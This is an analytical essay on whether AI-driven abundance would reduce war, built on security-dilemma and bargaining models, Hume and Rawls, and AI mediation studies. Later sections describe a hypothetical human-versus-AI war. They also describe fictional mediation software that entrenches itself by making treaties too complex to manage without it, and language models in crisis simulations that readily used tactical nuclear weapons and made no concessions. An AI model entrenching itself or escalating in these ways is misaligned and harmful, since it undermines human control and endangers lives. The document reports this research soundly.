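Measures that make one state safer tend to make others less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, traced it to the lack of any authority above states that could protect them, which leaves each state to protect itself. Britain, for example, imported much of its food and needed a navy that could keep the shipping lanes open. A navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut those countries off from their colonies,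 whatever the British government intended.

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to arm, and neither wants anything the other owns. The table shows how well off each country is on a scale from 0 to 4, with A's score first. Arms cost money, so even an armed country with an unarmed neighbour scores only 3.

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not arm** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
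| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if neither arms, but A can't be sure what B will do. If A thinks B will arm with probability p, its expected payoff is 4 − 4p if it stays unarmed and 3 − p if it arms, so it arms whenever p is more than a third. B reasons the same way, and might arm simply because it expects A to be suspicious.

Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely when a state loses less by trusting a rival that turns out to be hostile. If mountains or good fortifications raised an unarmed country's score in the example from 0 to 1.5, A would stay unarmed until p reached two-thirds. In his account, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether defence is easier than attack and whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

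| | Others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones | Others can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence is easier** | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone | Arming causes alarm, but every state can still be safe |
| **Attack is easier** | Peaceful states can show what they are, but must watch for aggressors | Peaceful states look like aggressors and have reason to strike first |

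AI does badly on the second condition, because a data centre used to design medicines can also be used to design weapons. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. To tell civilian from military uses, inspectors would have to look so closely that they would learn a country's military and commercial secrets.

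The first condition looks better. Fearon, who wrote another of the essays, guesses that AI will favour defence on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons make them easier to hit. He also expects AI to improve the hacking of military systems, which could leave commanders unsure whether their equipment would work and so slower to begin an operation. He admits that the opposite could happen if only one side could find and remove the other's hidden code.

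### Relative gains

A state that worries about its safety may turn down a deal that would make it richer, if the deal would make a rival richer still. In the 1980s the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that this concern for relative gains, meaning gains measured against a rival's, often prevents cooperation. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it minds falling behind. If a deal brings A 3 and B 6, it is worth 3 − 3k to A, so A refuses when k is above 1. If AI made both gains a thousand times larger, the deal would be worth 3,000 − 3,000k, and A would still refuse when k is above 1. On Grieco's account, more output does not by itself make a lopsided deal acceptable.

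Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the problem shrinks when there are many states. Suppose A and B are two of twenty equal countries and the others gain nothing from the deal. A falls 3 behind B but moves 3 ahead of each of the other eighteen. If A refused the deal, it would stay level with B but give up its lead over the rest. Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation when there are only two rivals, and the race to build advanced AI is mostly between the United States and China.

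Powell (1991) explained in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* why states would care if a partner gained more than they did. In his model, states want only to be well off themselves, but a partner that gains more may later use its advantage to attack. A state can ignore the gap and take the deal if war would harm the partner too much for it ever to attack, but not if the partner would lose little by fighting. Belgium can now welcome trade that enriches Germany more than itself because it doesn't expect Germany to invade, whereas in 1914 it had good reason to fear an invasion.

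In Powell's account, states care about relative gains out of concern for their safety rather than envy, and safety is easier to address. A state that simply hates to be behind will object to any unequal deal, but one that fears attack might accept a very unequal deal if it were sure that its partner could not turn the money into military power.

### How the prospect of plenty can start a war

Fearon's second route to war was the commitment problem, a state's inability to bind itself to a deal. In his 2006 article, Powell showed that several kinds of commitment problem have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. A state that is about to grow stronger would like to avoid war by offering its rival concessions, but it would have to make most of them later, when it will no longer need to. The rival expects this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

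A two-period example shows what abundance does to this problem. Suppose A and B have an income of 1 to divide now and an income of K to divide later. The winner of a war takes all the income in both periods, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A has a 70% chance of winning now but only a 50% chance later, because B is catching up. If A attacks now, it can expect

0.7(1 + K) − 0.1.

To keep the peace, B can give A all of today's income, which is worth 1. But B can't credibly promise A more than 0.5K − 0.1 of the later income, which is what A could get by fighting at that point.

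| | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Peace: A's income now | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Peace: A's income later | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| **Peace: total for A** | **1.4** | **5.9** |
| **War now: A's expected total** | **1.3** | **7.6** |

A prefers peace when income stays the same but war when income is about to grow tenfold, even though peace would make it almost six times as rich as it could possibly be today. The expected growth causes the war because a rival may come to control the new wealth. A's preference switches at K = 1.5.

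The war is still wasteful. With K = 10, A expects 7.6 from the war and B expects 3.2, a total of 10.8, while peace would leave them 11 to share. A would accept peace if it could count on getting 6.6 of the later 10. But B could get 4.9 by fighting later, so B would never leave A more than 5.1.

Growth also makes A less tolerant of losing power. With K = 1, A would attack only if its chance of winning fell by more than 30 percentage points. With K = 10, it would attack if that chance fell by more than 3 points.

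Peace is slightly better for A in Powell's own model, because the declining state makes the offers and keeps whatever the two save by not fighting later. Peace is then worth 1.6 to A when K is 1 and 6.1 when K is 10. That raises the turning point to 2.5, but A still attacks if it expects tenfold growth.

German leaders reasoned like this before the First World War. Russia's economy was growing quickly, and its government spent the proceeds on soldiers and railways. Germany's foreign secretary later said that Moltke, the chief of staff, told him in 1914 that Russia would complete its rearmament in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Lebow attributed only about a fifth of wars to fear for security, which is hard to reconcile with Taylor's claim, though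 Lebow covered a much longer period.

A rising state might try to avoid such a war by growing less. Liu and Wen (2021) modelled this possibility for trade in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*. In their model, the rising state can keep trade barriers that shrink the future market, so that its rival has less to fight over. In the two-period example, if K would otherwise be 2, B can expect 0.8 from the war that follows and 0.85 from peace with K held down to 1.5, so it does slightly better by limiting growth. If K would otherwise be 10, B expects 3.2 from a war and would rather fight than give up so much growth.

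Liu and Wen see this pattern in relations between the United States and China. Trade barriers stayed high until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, trade then grew enormously, and the United States began a trade war in 2018. Their evidence is a single case, and the conflict consisted of tariffs rather than fighting. Still, in their model a larger prize makes rivals less peaceful, contrary to the usual hope.

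### What the result depends on

The example assumes that value rises in proportion to income. If each extra unit of income is worth less than the one before, A has less reason to attack. Suppose the value of an income is its square root, so that ten times the income is worth only 3.2 times as much, and war again subtracts 0.1 from that value. The table shows how the later 10 units could be divided without a war.

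| Value of income | Least A needs later to prefer peace now | Most B would concede later |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Square root | 3.3 | 7.8 |

If each extra unit of income is worth as much as the last, no division satisfies both states, but if each is worth less than the last, an even split and many unequal ones would. A still has to trust B not to offer as little as possible. If A expected to get only the 2.2 units that would just keep it from fighting later, it would attack now. Even then, A would have no reason to attack if all the later income were worth no more than 1.5 times as much as today's. People whose wants are limited would therefore have little reason to start this kind of war.

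The example also assumes that war destroys a fixed amount while income grows. In one of Powell's models, war destroys a constant share of everything. If A's chance of winning falls by 20 percentage points, A keeps what the two sides save by not fighting later, and war would destroy more than a sixth of all income, then no amount of expected growth makes attacking worthwhile. A full nuclear war would destroy far more than a sixth, but a brief cyberattack on a rival's data centres might destroy far less, so the argument applies better to sabotage than to invasion.

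Finally, B can't make binding promises or pay A more than today's income. Borrowing might remove the second limit. Liu and Wen mention a 2022 model by Krainin and colleagues in which access to capital markets can solve the commitment problem. In the example with linear value, B could borrow 1.7 from other countries and give it to A now, along with today's income. A would then have as much as it expected from war, and B could repay the loan later and still be better off than if it had fought. But the lenders would have to believe that a much stronger B would repay them.

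### Preventive war over advanced AI

In a study for the American research organization RAND, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of a preventive war over AI to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to fight to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

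That fits the two-period example, in which the attacker is the state that is stronger now and expects to lose its lead. A country with the only AGI would be in that position once others began to catch up. The United States was in a similar position after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. In 1953, before the Soviets had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring them indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

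Powell uses Eisenhower's letter to illustrate a separate reason for war, which is that deterring an enemy indefinitely can cost more than defeating it once. If a state spends 5% of its income on deterrence every year, a war that destroyed a year's income would pay for itself after 20 years, provided the state was sure to win and could then disarm. Abundance would not necessarily weaken this incentive, because deterrence might take the same share of a larger income, as fighting does in the guns-and-butter model.

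The risk depends heavily on what leaders believe. In his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes a RAND report which found that a preventive attack is more likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. It is most likely if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. In the two-period example, these leaders expect a large K and a large fall in their chance of winning.

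Clark calls this a trap for people who advise governments, because telling leaders about powerful AI might make them more willing to attack. This is a serious problem for Drexler's hope that officials would discuss the coming growth early. On RAND's account, an official who believes the growth forecast but not the promise to share the growth is more dangerous than one who believes neither.

Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang have proposed that great powers deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a RAND newsletter, calls the idea compelling but recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy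 for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Such preparations would give a state less reason to attack a rival that is ahead, because it would expect to survive coming second.

### Whether a slow or uncertain shift is safer

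In Powell's model, war follows when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. A slower shift gives them time to adjust the terms of the peace. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an IAPS paper on superintelligence, makes the related argument that if AI takes months or years to advance from one level to the next, a rival such as China would probably notice and respond, which makes a sudden, decisive American lead less likely. The rival could respond by trying to catch up or by attacking, and a slow shift leaves time for either.

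Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's progress, and that faster and more open development would end that period sooner. Brundage replies that speed is itself dangerous, because companies and governments in a race cut corners on safety. Both could be right, because they are worried about different causes of war and accidents. Faster development might reduce the private information that leads states to misjudge each other, but also enlarge the shift in power that makes them want to attack.

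When the stakes are very large, uncertainty about whether the shift will happen prevents an attack only if the doubt is strong. Suppose A thinks B may never catch up, in which case A's chance of winning stays at 70%. With K = 2, A attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than 75% likely. With K = 10, a likelihood of just over 15% is enough.

Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024) that a lasting slowdown in AI development would reduce the risk of war, but that a temporary pause could increase it, because progress might be even faster afterwards and some states might continue in secret. A pause would be more useful if governments used it to agree on what to do next.

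### Safety without equal wealth

Drexler's answer is that one side's wealth need not threaten the other's safety. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* asserts that defence can be made stable even if resources are very unequal, but defers the argument for this claim. If the claim is true, B could become a hundred times richer without giving A any reason to attack, and the example above would no longer apply.

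The best evidence for Drexler comes from nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but Fearon points out that its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945 a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Fearon concludes that even massive growth from AI would not let a country take over a nuclear-armed opponent.

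Fearon disagrees with Amodei's worry that AI might find and destroy nuclear-armed submarines. He thinks such an attack would require thousands of steps to go right the first time, with no chance of a realistic test. The defender could also make an attack harder by deploying decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or hiding weapons on the seabed. A colleague of Fearon's suggested moving missile submarines to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships couldn't follow. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a port.

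Fearon's case is strong for a state that has prepared its nuclear forces well. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the others could not rely on them if a much richer neighbour attacked. Fearon also accepts that AI might help a country seize less important territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. And if leaders wrongly believed that a rival was about to neutralize their weapons, they might attack anyway. In his own essay for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses this gap between the real balance of power and what leaders think it is.

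The security that nuclear weapons provide is also a grim version of what Drexler has in mind. North Korea is safe because it can kill millions of people rather than because it can stop an invading army. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is poorer, but both sides may accept too much risk.

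Drexler's preferred defence, which he proposed in 1987, was "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine what this would require. Rivals would have to be able to check that the limits worked and that nobody could remove them. The shields would also have to make up most of a country's arsenal, or the country could attack with its other weapons. And they would have to recognize an attack reliably, even though the owner might fake one to unlock its weapons and an enemy might hide a real one.

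A simpler limit might be easier to trust. A missile that switched itself off on entering a particular country's airspace would only have to detect its location, not determine who had started a war. But its owner could not use it to retaliate against that country either, and would need another means of deterrence.

### Reassuring a rival

Patell and Guest mainly discuss what the United States could do if it seemed likely to get powerful AI well before anyone else. They use "trampling" to mean an attack on another country's survival by a state with an overwhelming advantage, and ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not trample them.

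In this model, a rival attacks early if it expects to lose more by waiting. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States trampled it and 20 by fighting a preventive war. It would attack only if it thought the chance of being trampled was above 20%. China would be trampled only if an overwhelming advantage is possible, the United States is on course to get it, and American leaders want to use it. If China thinks each of these is 50% likely given the ones before, the overall chance is 12.5% and it waits. If it raises each estimate to 60%, the overall chance is 21.6% and it attacks. The United States would not have to remove every doubt about its intentions, but it would have to take each one seriously.

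Promises alone would do little, as in Fearon's model of bluffing. Spending money to show goodwill would not help much either. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, so it would be willing to pay to look peaceful and then attack once it was strong enough. Today's leaders also cannot speak for their successors, or be sure how they themselves would behave with so much power.

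A deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its promise could change its incentives as well as its image. But abundance makes it hard to set the amount, because a sum enormous today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that would stay scarce, such as prized historical artefacts. Another possibility is to keep many of the AI chips in a country the United States does not control. American companies could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.

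Foreign hosting would give other states some power over AI as well as a share of its output. Cotton-Barratt thinks sharing power is essential, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake and would not be satisfied with material benefits alone. Sharing power also addresses the commitment problem more directly than sharing goods does. If B controls all the machines, it can stop paying A whenever it likes, but if A can switch off half of them, B has a reason to keep paying. This arrangement would also give each side a new way to threaten the other.

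The United States could also limit what its AI systems are able or willing to do. For example, developers could train them to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Patell and Guest doubt that developers can yet make such refusals reliable. Rivals would also need proof that nobody had retrained the systems or built others in a secret data centre. A limit on weapons design might also have to cover much ordinary science, since many discoveries have military uses.

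Some steps would need no new technology. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, including one that used no human soldiers, and could tighten the rules on reporting covert action. The US defence authorization act for the 2026 fiscal year provides for a steering committee on advanced AI, whose duties include proposing guardrails against AI misuse. Patell and Guest suggest that the committee could reaffirm respect for other countries' sovereignty or oppose AI-enabled first strikes. A worried rival might not believe such a statement, because making it would require almost no sacrifice.

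### Smaller wars

Most of this work concerns a direct clash between the United States and China. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that could draw the great powers in. They break the risk into the number of such conflicts, the share in which great powers take opposite sides, the share of those that face pressure to escalate, and the share of those that nobody defuses.

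They don't quantify the risk, but invented figures show how the factors combine. Suppose there are 60 conflicts a year, great powers back opposite sides in a tenth of them, a tenth of those come close to escalating, and diplomacy succeeds in 95% of those cases. A great-power war would then occur about every 33 years, or about every 17 years if diplomacy succeeded only 90% of the time.

Kempkey and colleagues worry most that a proxy war could lead to a great-power war. None did during the Cold War, which they credit to direct communication, hours to decide and a shared understanding of what would provoke a nuclear response. AI could leave leaders less time to decide and produce many convincing fakes during a crisis. It could also help by verifying what had happened or improving communication between governments. They claim to know only the likely direction of these effects, not their size,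 and all of the effects depend on capable AI spreading to the countries and groups involved.

Pakistan and India now have rival great powers as patrons. Making both countries and their patrons rich would not settle who should rule Kashmir, and it would let each patron send more weapons.

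## What compromise needs, and whether AI could supply it

If people had nothing left to dispute, they would have no reason to compromise or go to war. The Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined such a world in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), and his account shows how much that world would have to supply.

### Hume's world of plenty

Hume imagined a world where nature gave each person "whatever his most voracious appetites can want", without work or any doubt that the supply would last. He argued that people in that world would never have thought of property. A theft would harm nobody, because the victim could take something equally good. Justice, by which Hume mostly meant the rules of ownership, would be useless. He thought people already left air and water unowned, although in some dry countries they might own the water and leave the land in common.

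Hume's remarks about the sea are a bigger problem for optimists. A ship does not use up the water it sails on, and advocates of open seas relied on this fact. But the profits of navigation are limited, and Hume thought nobody would have claimed to rule the ocean if they had been unlimited. States contested the sea, though it was abundant, because it gave them access to scarce profits. Cheap rocket fuel could likewise lead states to compete for the few good sites on the Moon if it made them easier to reach.

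Hume's imaginary plenty also covers only "external conveniencies" such as food and clothing. The poets who described a golden age filled the rivers with wine and milk, but they also removed avarice, ambition and cruelty from the people, which Hume considered the greater benefit. He argued that if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, they would not need property even if goods were scarce.

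That may be too hopeful. In *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, Estlund (2016) argues that questions of justice might still arise among morally flawless people. For example, two well-meaning governments could disagree about which of them should manage a shared river.

### Conflicting aims and unequal power

The American philosopher John Rawls developed Hume's idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he called the conditions that give rise to questions of justice the "circumstances of justice". Taylor's *The Circumstances of Justice* (2014) describes them as what makes human cooperation both necessary and possible. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* explains that Rawls included two kinds. The objective circumstances are a moderate scarcity of resources, and the subjective ones are people's conflicting goals and values.

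Ending scarcity would not end conflicts over values. Suppose two religious communities share a town and have all the food, housing and energy they could use. One wants the law to close every business on its holy day, and the other wants them open. The town can have only one law on the matter, so the communities still have something to fight or compromise over.

Rawls specified moderate scarcity because having too few resources is also a problem. The Seven Pillars Institute's *Justice, Circumstances of* explains that when resources can't meet even people's minimal desires, cooperation breaks down because its benefits will never satisfy them. Hume's examples were a shipwreck and a starving city under siege, where he thought nobody could expect people to respect property.

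This suggests a more modest way for growth to help. Suppose two villages each need 60 tonnes of grain to survive the winter, but have only 100 tonnes between them. No division feeds both. If the harvest rises to 140 tonnes, any division that gives each village at least 60 feeds both. The villages are still far from abundance and have 20 tonnes to argue about, but a peaceful settlement no longer requires one of them to starve.

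Compromise also needs some balance of power. Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak to resist them or make them regret an injury. He thought humans ought to treat such creatures gently, but the rules of justice would not apply, and the creatures would keep their possessions only by permission. He added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves in this position towards Native Americans, and had abandoned all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

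The bargaining model gives the same result. B could keep part of the prize only because A might lose the war and would suffer losses in fighting it. If A were certain to win and would lose nothing, it would accept no less than the whole prize. Goldstein therefore limits his argument about war between humans and AIs to AIs with roughly human-level power. A far stronger AI would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. Abundance would not protect the weaker side, because the stronger side could take its goods at any time.

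### Lines that keep a war limited

Enemies need a limit on the fighting, such as a river that neither army crosses, to keep a small war small. Removing limits on supply would not give them a limit of this kind.

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained how enemies can find such lines, sometimes without talking. If several people each name a positive number, and win a prize only if they all name the same one, they tend to choose 1, simply because each expects the others to think of it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. In war, a focal point is a conspicuous line or rule that opponents can settle on because each expects the other to see it.

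Goldstein uses a simple game to show why this matters. The numbers below are his payoffs multiplied by ten, with A's first.

| | B fights a limited war | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights a limited war** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A fights a total war** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the earlier arming example, both sides do best if both hold back, but each has to trust the other to do so. With these numbers, A holds back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. A line that both sides can see makes each more confident that the other will stop there.

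In Schelling's example, an army that gives up part of an island has no obvious place to stop retreating before the shore. "Except at the water's edge, all movement is a matter of degree," he wrote. In the Korean War, the United States generally kept its aircraft from crossing the Yalu River into China, and China did not attack American bases in Japan. In 1999, India ordered its forces not to cross the line that divides Kashmir, although this made it harder to retake the posts near Kargil.

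Weapons can provide lines too. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War had poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. "No gas" is an easier rule to follow than "a little gas", which leaves open how much is allowed. The rule against nuclear weapons works similarly. A small nuclear bomb may do less damage than a large conventional raid, but every government would notice if one were used.

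A limit is more likely to last if each side can break it in the same way. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that the United States aim at an enemy's military forces instead of its cities, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. The proposal relied on the threat of striking the enemy's cities in return, which makes sense only if the enemy has cities.

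### Opponents without cities or civilians

AI systems at war with humanity might have no cities, civilians or territory. Goldstein argues that this would leave the two sides without the focal points that have kept many human wars limited. If any AI system could join the fighting, humans would have no AI civilians to offer to spare in return for their own safety. The systems might run in data centres inside human cities, where humans could not easily attack them without killing their own people. A ban on biological weapons would protect only humans, because pathogens can't infect computers.

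Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities in advance. Humans could give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides could fight or bargain over its borders. They could also separate civilian AI systems from military ones. Another proposal, adapted from a 1955 idea of the physicist Leo Szilard's, is to publish a list matching each human city to a computing cluster that humans would destroy if that city were destroyed.

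The list would deter an AI only if the AI valued the cluster roughly as much as humans value the city, and an AI with copies elsewhere might not. A territory would give AI systems something to lose, but also a place to build weapons out of sight. All this assumes that AI systems have goals opposed to humanity's and can act together, which is far from certain.

Two human states with automated armies would still have borders, cities and civilians, so Goldstein's argument applies to them only in part. But some of the lines that limit war would become less clear. Orbit has no natural boundaries like rivers, and the same data centre might run a country's hospitals and its drones. If one side attacked the data centre as a military target and the other saw this as an attack on its hospitals, a strike meant to be limited could look like the start of total war.

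Wars also end because people can't bear any more losses. In *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie (2024) ask what would stop a war fought by machines that feel no pain. They compare such a machine to a chess program with no rule for when the game ends, which could play to the last pawn. Abundance could make this worse. Armies have often had to stop fighting because they ran out of soldiers, shells or money, but a state whose factories replaced every lost robot would not face that limit.

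### Machines that trade territory

In the same essay, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie describe a more hopeful scenario, in which AI systems in charge of states might never go to war. People have long fought for triumph or honour, but machines, they say, have no conception of either, at least for now. The systems might instead calculate what each side could expect from fighting and transfer territory accordingly. The three also acknowledge that machines that cared about results but not individual lives might fight terrible wars of attrition.

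In the peaceful version, AI prevents war without making land or anything else less scarce. The machines find a settlement within the bargaining range and carry it out. For example, if A had a 60% chance of winning land worth 100 in a war, the machines might give A land worth 60.

The people living on that land would change countries because of a calculation, and they might resist, especially if they held the place sacred. The next calculation would then have to include the cost of occupying it. A transfer can also change the balance of power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967 and which gives its holder the military advantage of high ground. If gaining a strategic hill raised A's chance of winning from 60% to 70%, A could then demand another 10%. B would foresee this and might fight to keep the hill.

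The scenario also depends on machines that ignore honour, but a government that cared about its rank could instruct its AI to defend that rank.

### Checking claims and keeping promises

AI might reduce war more modestly by helping human governments overcome the obstacles to a settlement. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists several ways it could do so, including better translation, rewards for truthful disclosure, and new kinds of contract.

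Verification addresses the problem of private information. In 1904, Japan could not prove its strength to Russia without revealing its plan of attack. A computer program that both governments trusted could have avoided this by reading their military secrets, reporting only Japan's chance of winning, and erasing everything else. In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning at 75% and B put A's chance at 50%, which ruled out a deal. If both accepted the program's estimate of 65%, any division giving A between 55 and 75 would be better for both than war.

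Each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the program or fed it false documents. The program would also do better at counting missiles than at judging how much suffering a government would accept, which may not be written down anywhere. AI is also giving states more to hide. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect companies and countries to stop publishing AI research, or even to publish misleading results. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on fission, and worked out that the United States was building an atomic bomb.

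Conditional commitments address the fear that the other side will not keep its word. Clarke and Whittlestone mention assurance contracts for nuclear disarmament, in which a promise takes effect only if enough others make it too. Nine nuclear-armed states could each agree to give up their weapons if the other eight did the same, so none would have to go first. The contract would still need inspectors, because it would not stop a state from hiding a few bombs afterwards.

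An unbreakable contract would do more. In the two-period example, where income was about to grow tenfold, A would have kept the peace in return for 6.6 of the later 10 units, but B could not credibly promise more than 5.1. A contract that forced B to hand over 6.7 would give A 7.7 in total and B 3.3, slightly more than the 7.6 and 3.2 they could expect from war. Software could enforce the contract if it controlled the later income, for example by running the machines that produced it. But B would be much stronger by then and might seize the machines.

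Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, propose research on sharing control of powerful AI systems, partly to prevent wars over who controls them. They warn that a deal can look good to both sides only because they expect different things. Suppose A is 80% sure that an AI boom is coming, and B is 80% sure that it isn't. A mediator proposes that A get 90 of 100 units if the boom comes, and that B get 90 if it doesn't. Each side expects 74 units and signs, but one will end up with 10. That side might then prefer a war, which in the original example was worth 50 to A and 30 to B.

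### AI as a mediator

Mediation helps when a deal exists but neither side has found it, or neither wants to be the first to propose it. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie think people might accept a machine as an impartial third party, as a couple in a bitter divorce might accept a mediator.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of AI mediation on political disagreements. The system was called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group first wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in an election and showed the group the leading drafts. The members voted on these,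 criticized the winner and voted again on revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators more than 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the mediation, but sharing opinions alone did not have this effect. So the mediator did more than pass information between people. This is encouraging, given Kirshner's point that people with the same information can still disagree.

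A majority of 56% is modest, and the AI's bigger advantage may be speed. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. The machine first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, then gave minority opinions extra weight after processing the criticisms.

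Peace talks would be much harder. The participants lived in Britain, did not have to act on the statements and had little reason to lie about their views, whereas negotiators have strong reasons to exaggerate. The system is partly protected against this because it uses rankings, which don't record how strongly anyone claims to feel. But an election is the wrong way to choose a treaty between two states, since either can refuse to sign. An earlier version of the system could choose the statement that left its least satisfied participant as satisfied as possible, which is closer to what a peace mediator needs.

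People may also agree to a statement because it is vague. In 1967, the United Nations Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", and governments have argued ever since about whether this means all of them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a further objection, made by Volpe, that a system designed to produce agreement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. This is a serious objection for democratic debate, but less so for negotiations whose purpose is an agreement.

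Mediation still takes participants' time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that would deliberate for them. Two governments' AI representatives could compare millions of possible treaties overnight. But each government would have to tell its representative the least it would accept, and if the other side's spies learned that minimum, the other side could refuse to offer anything more.

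A badly designed mediator could make war more likely. Critch and Russell describe a fictional company whose software learns to maximize its own use. The software settles the small disputes that bother officials while making treaties so complicated that governments can't manage without it. International trade slowly declines, and wars become more frequent.

### Language models in simulated crises

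Current language models have not behaved much like the calm traders of territory that Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie imagined. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each leader announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns.

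At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but no model chose one, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The models distinguished between conventional and nuclear weapons but readily used nuclear ones. They were much more reluctant to move from tactical strikes to all-out nuclear war, so Payne concludes that they set the critical line far higher than people do. If a government draws that line at the first nuclear explosion and its opponent's AI draws it at the destruction of cities, the AI could launch a strike that it classifies as limited but the government sees as the start of a nuclear war.

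GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline, but in only 17% of those without one. Two of its games ended in all-out nuclear war, though it had not chosen that either time. Random accidents in the simulation turned its final warning in one game and its smaller nuclear attack in the other into full-scale nuclear attacks.

Honour, or something close to it, also appeared in the models' reasoning. Claude, playing the leader of a declining power, accepted a high risk of escalation because looking weak would "end my personal legacy". Payne had given the leaders personalities, so Claude may only have been playing its part. But an AI trained on human writing can evidently reason about reputation as human leaders do, and the hopeful scenario assumes it would not.

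Payne's games had winners and losers, which may have encouraged aggression. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 situations written by experts, with no opponent to beat.

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 8 |
| Amount of data | 21 games | About 380,000 answers |
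| Use of nuclear weapons | 95% of games | Under 2% of answers about escalation |
| Willingness to compromise | No concessions | Cooperation on arms control in 28% to 59% of answers, depending on the model |

Part of the gap in nuclear use comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's two-player games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each player had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the competition between the players and the different models and instructions.

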